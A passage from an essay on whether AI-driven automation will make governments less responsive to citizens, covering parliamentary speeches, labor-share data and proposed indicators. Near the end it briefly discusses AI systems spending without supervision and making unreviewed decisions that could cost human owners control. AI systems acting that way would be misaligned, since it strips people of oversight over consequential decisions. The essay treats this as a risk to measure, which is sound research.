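Parties differ mostly over whether AI threatens workers. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a view described it as a threat, while parties of the center right and radical right mentioned opportunities in 80% to 86% of theirs. The radical right's position is surprising, because workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Parties in government were more favorable to AI than parties in opposition, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology.

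Parliaments mostly discuss how to speed up AI, a technology that many voters fear, and hardly mention compensation. This could be a sign that decoupling is under way, but voters may also not be demanding much yet. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a newsletter essay from May 2026, describes American opinion of AI as broadly negative but cites a Fox News poll in which at most 1% of respondents named AI as the country's most important issue. The essay also finds that bills on AI and work in US state legislatures are modest, and mostly limit how employers can use AI to monitor workers or decide whom to hire and fire. A responsive legislature might do about as much for an issue that so few voters put first.

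Speeches are also not policies, and AI has not yet clearly affected national labor shares, so there have been few losses to compensate. The correction hypothesis can be tested only once those losses occur. The essay suggests that a real backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least 2 percentage points and people blame AI, though it acknowledges that the number is speculative. If unemployment did rise that much and compensation remained at 2% of proposals for years afterwards, that would be much stronger evidence of decoupling than anything in the current debates.

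### Measurements that would separate the hypotheses

The most useful addition would be estimates of responsiveness that researchers repeat every few years with the same method. Enns showed that existing polls can't be used to tell whose views affect policy, because income groups mostly agree. When a model includes two groups whose opinions have a correlation of r, the variance of each group's estimated influence is proportional to 1 / (1 − r²). That factor is 8.6 at the 0.94 correlation between middle-income and affluent Americans, and 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5. A study of topics on which the groups disagree more could therefore be equally precise with less than a sixth as many proposals. Researchers would need to choose the topics in advance, to avoid the distortion that Enns found, and record what business groups wanted.

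Labor share figures would be more informative if statisticians could break down changes in the labor share by cause, since only some causes make employers need workers less. It would also help to know whether machines can build more machines without people, a question Trammell discusses in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*. One possible indicator is the labor share in the industries that make chips, robots, power plants and data centers. If it approached zero in those industries, the economy could grow without workers even while concerts and restaurants kept the national labor share high.

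Governments could publish the shares of their revenue that come from taxes on work, from taxes on property income, and from their few largest corporate taxpayers. If governments become less responsive to citizens because they rely less on taxes on work, the first share should fall before responsiveness does.

Almost no one collects the data needed to distinguish rich people's influence from that of AI systems. Tracking the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose, AI's share of output and its unsupervised spending, would help. So would measuring the share of decisions on loans, job applications, government contracts and benefit claims that no person reviews. If owners' share of income rose while people still made the important decisions, the rich would probably be the ones gaining influence. If unreviewed decisions spread to company strategy and public policy, owners could be losing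 control as well.

AI companies hold much of this information. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that they should concentrate on publishing data about how people use their systems and which jobs are disappearing, instead of designing a new social contract themselves. It also suggests policies that take effect automatically when an indicator crosses a set level. Such triggers would be most useful if there is a threshold, because by the time responsiveness had visibly fallen, voters might no longer be able to get new protections passed. The surveys would also have to begin before then, since no one can go back and ask people what they wanted.
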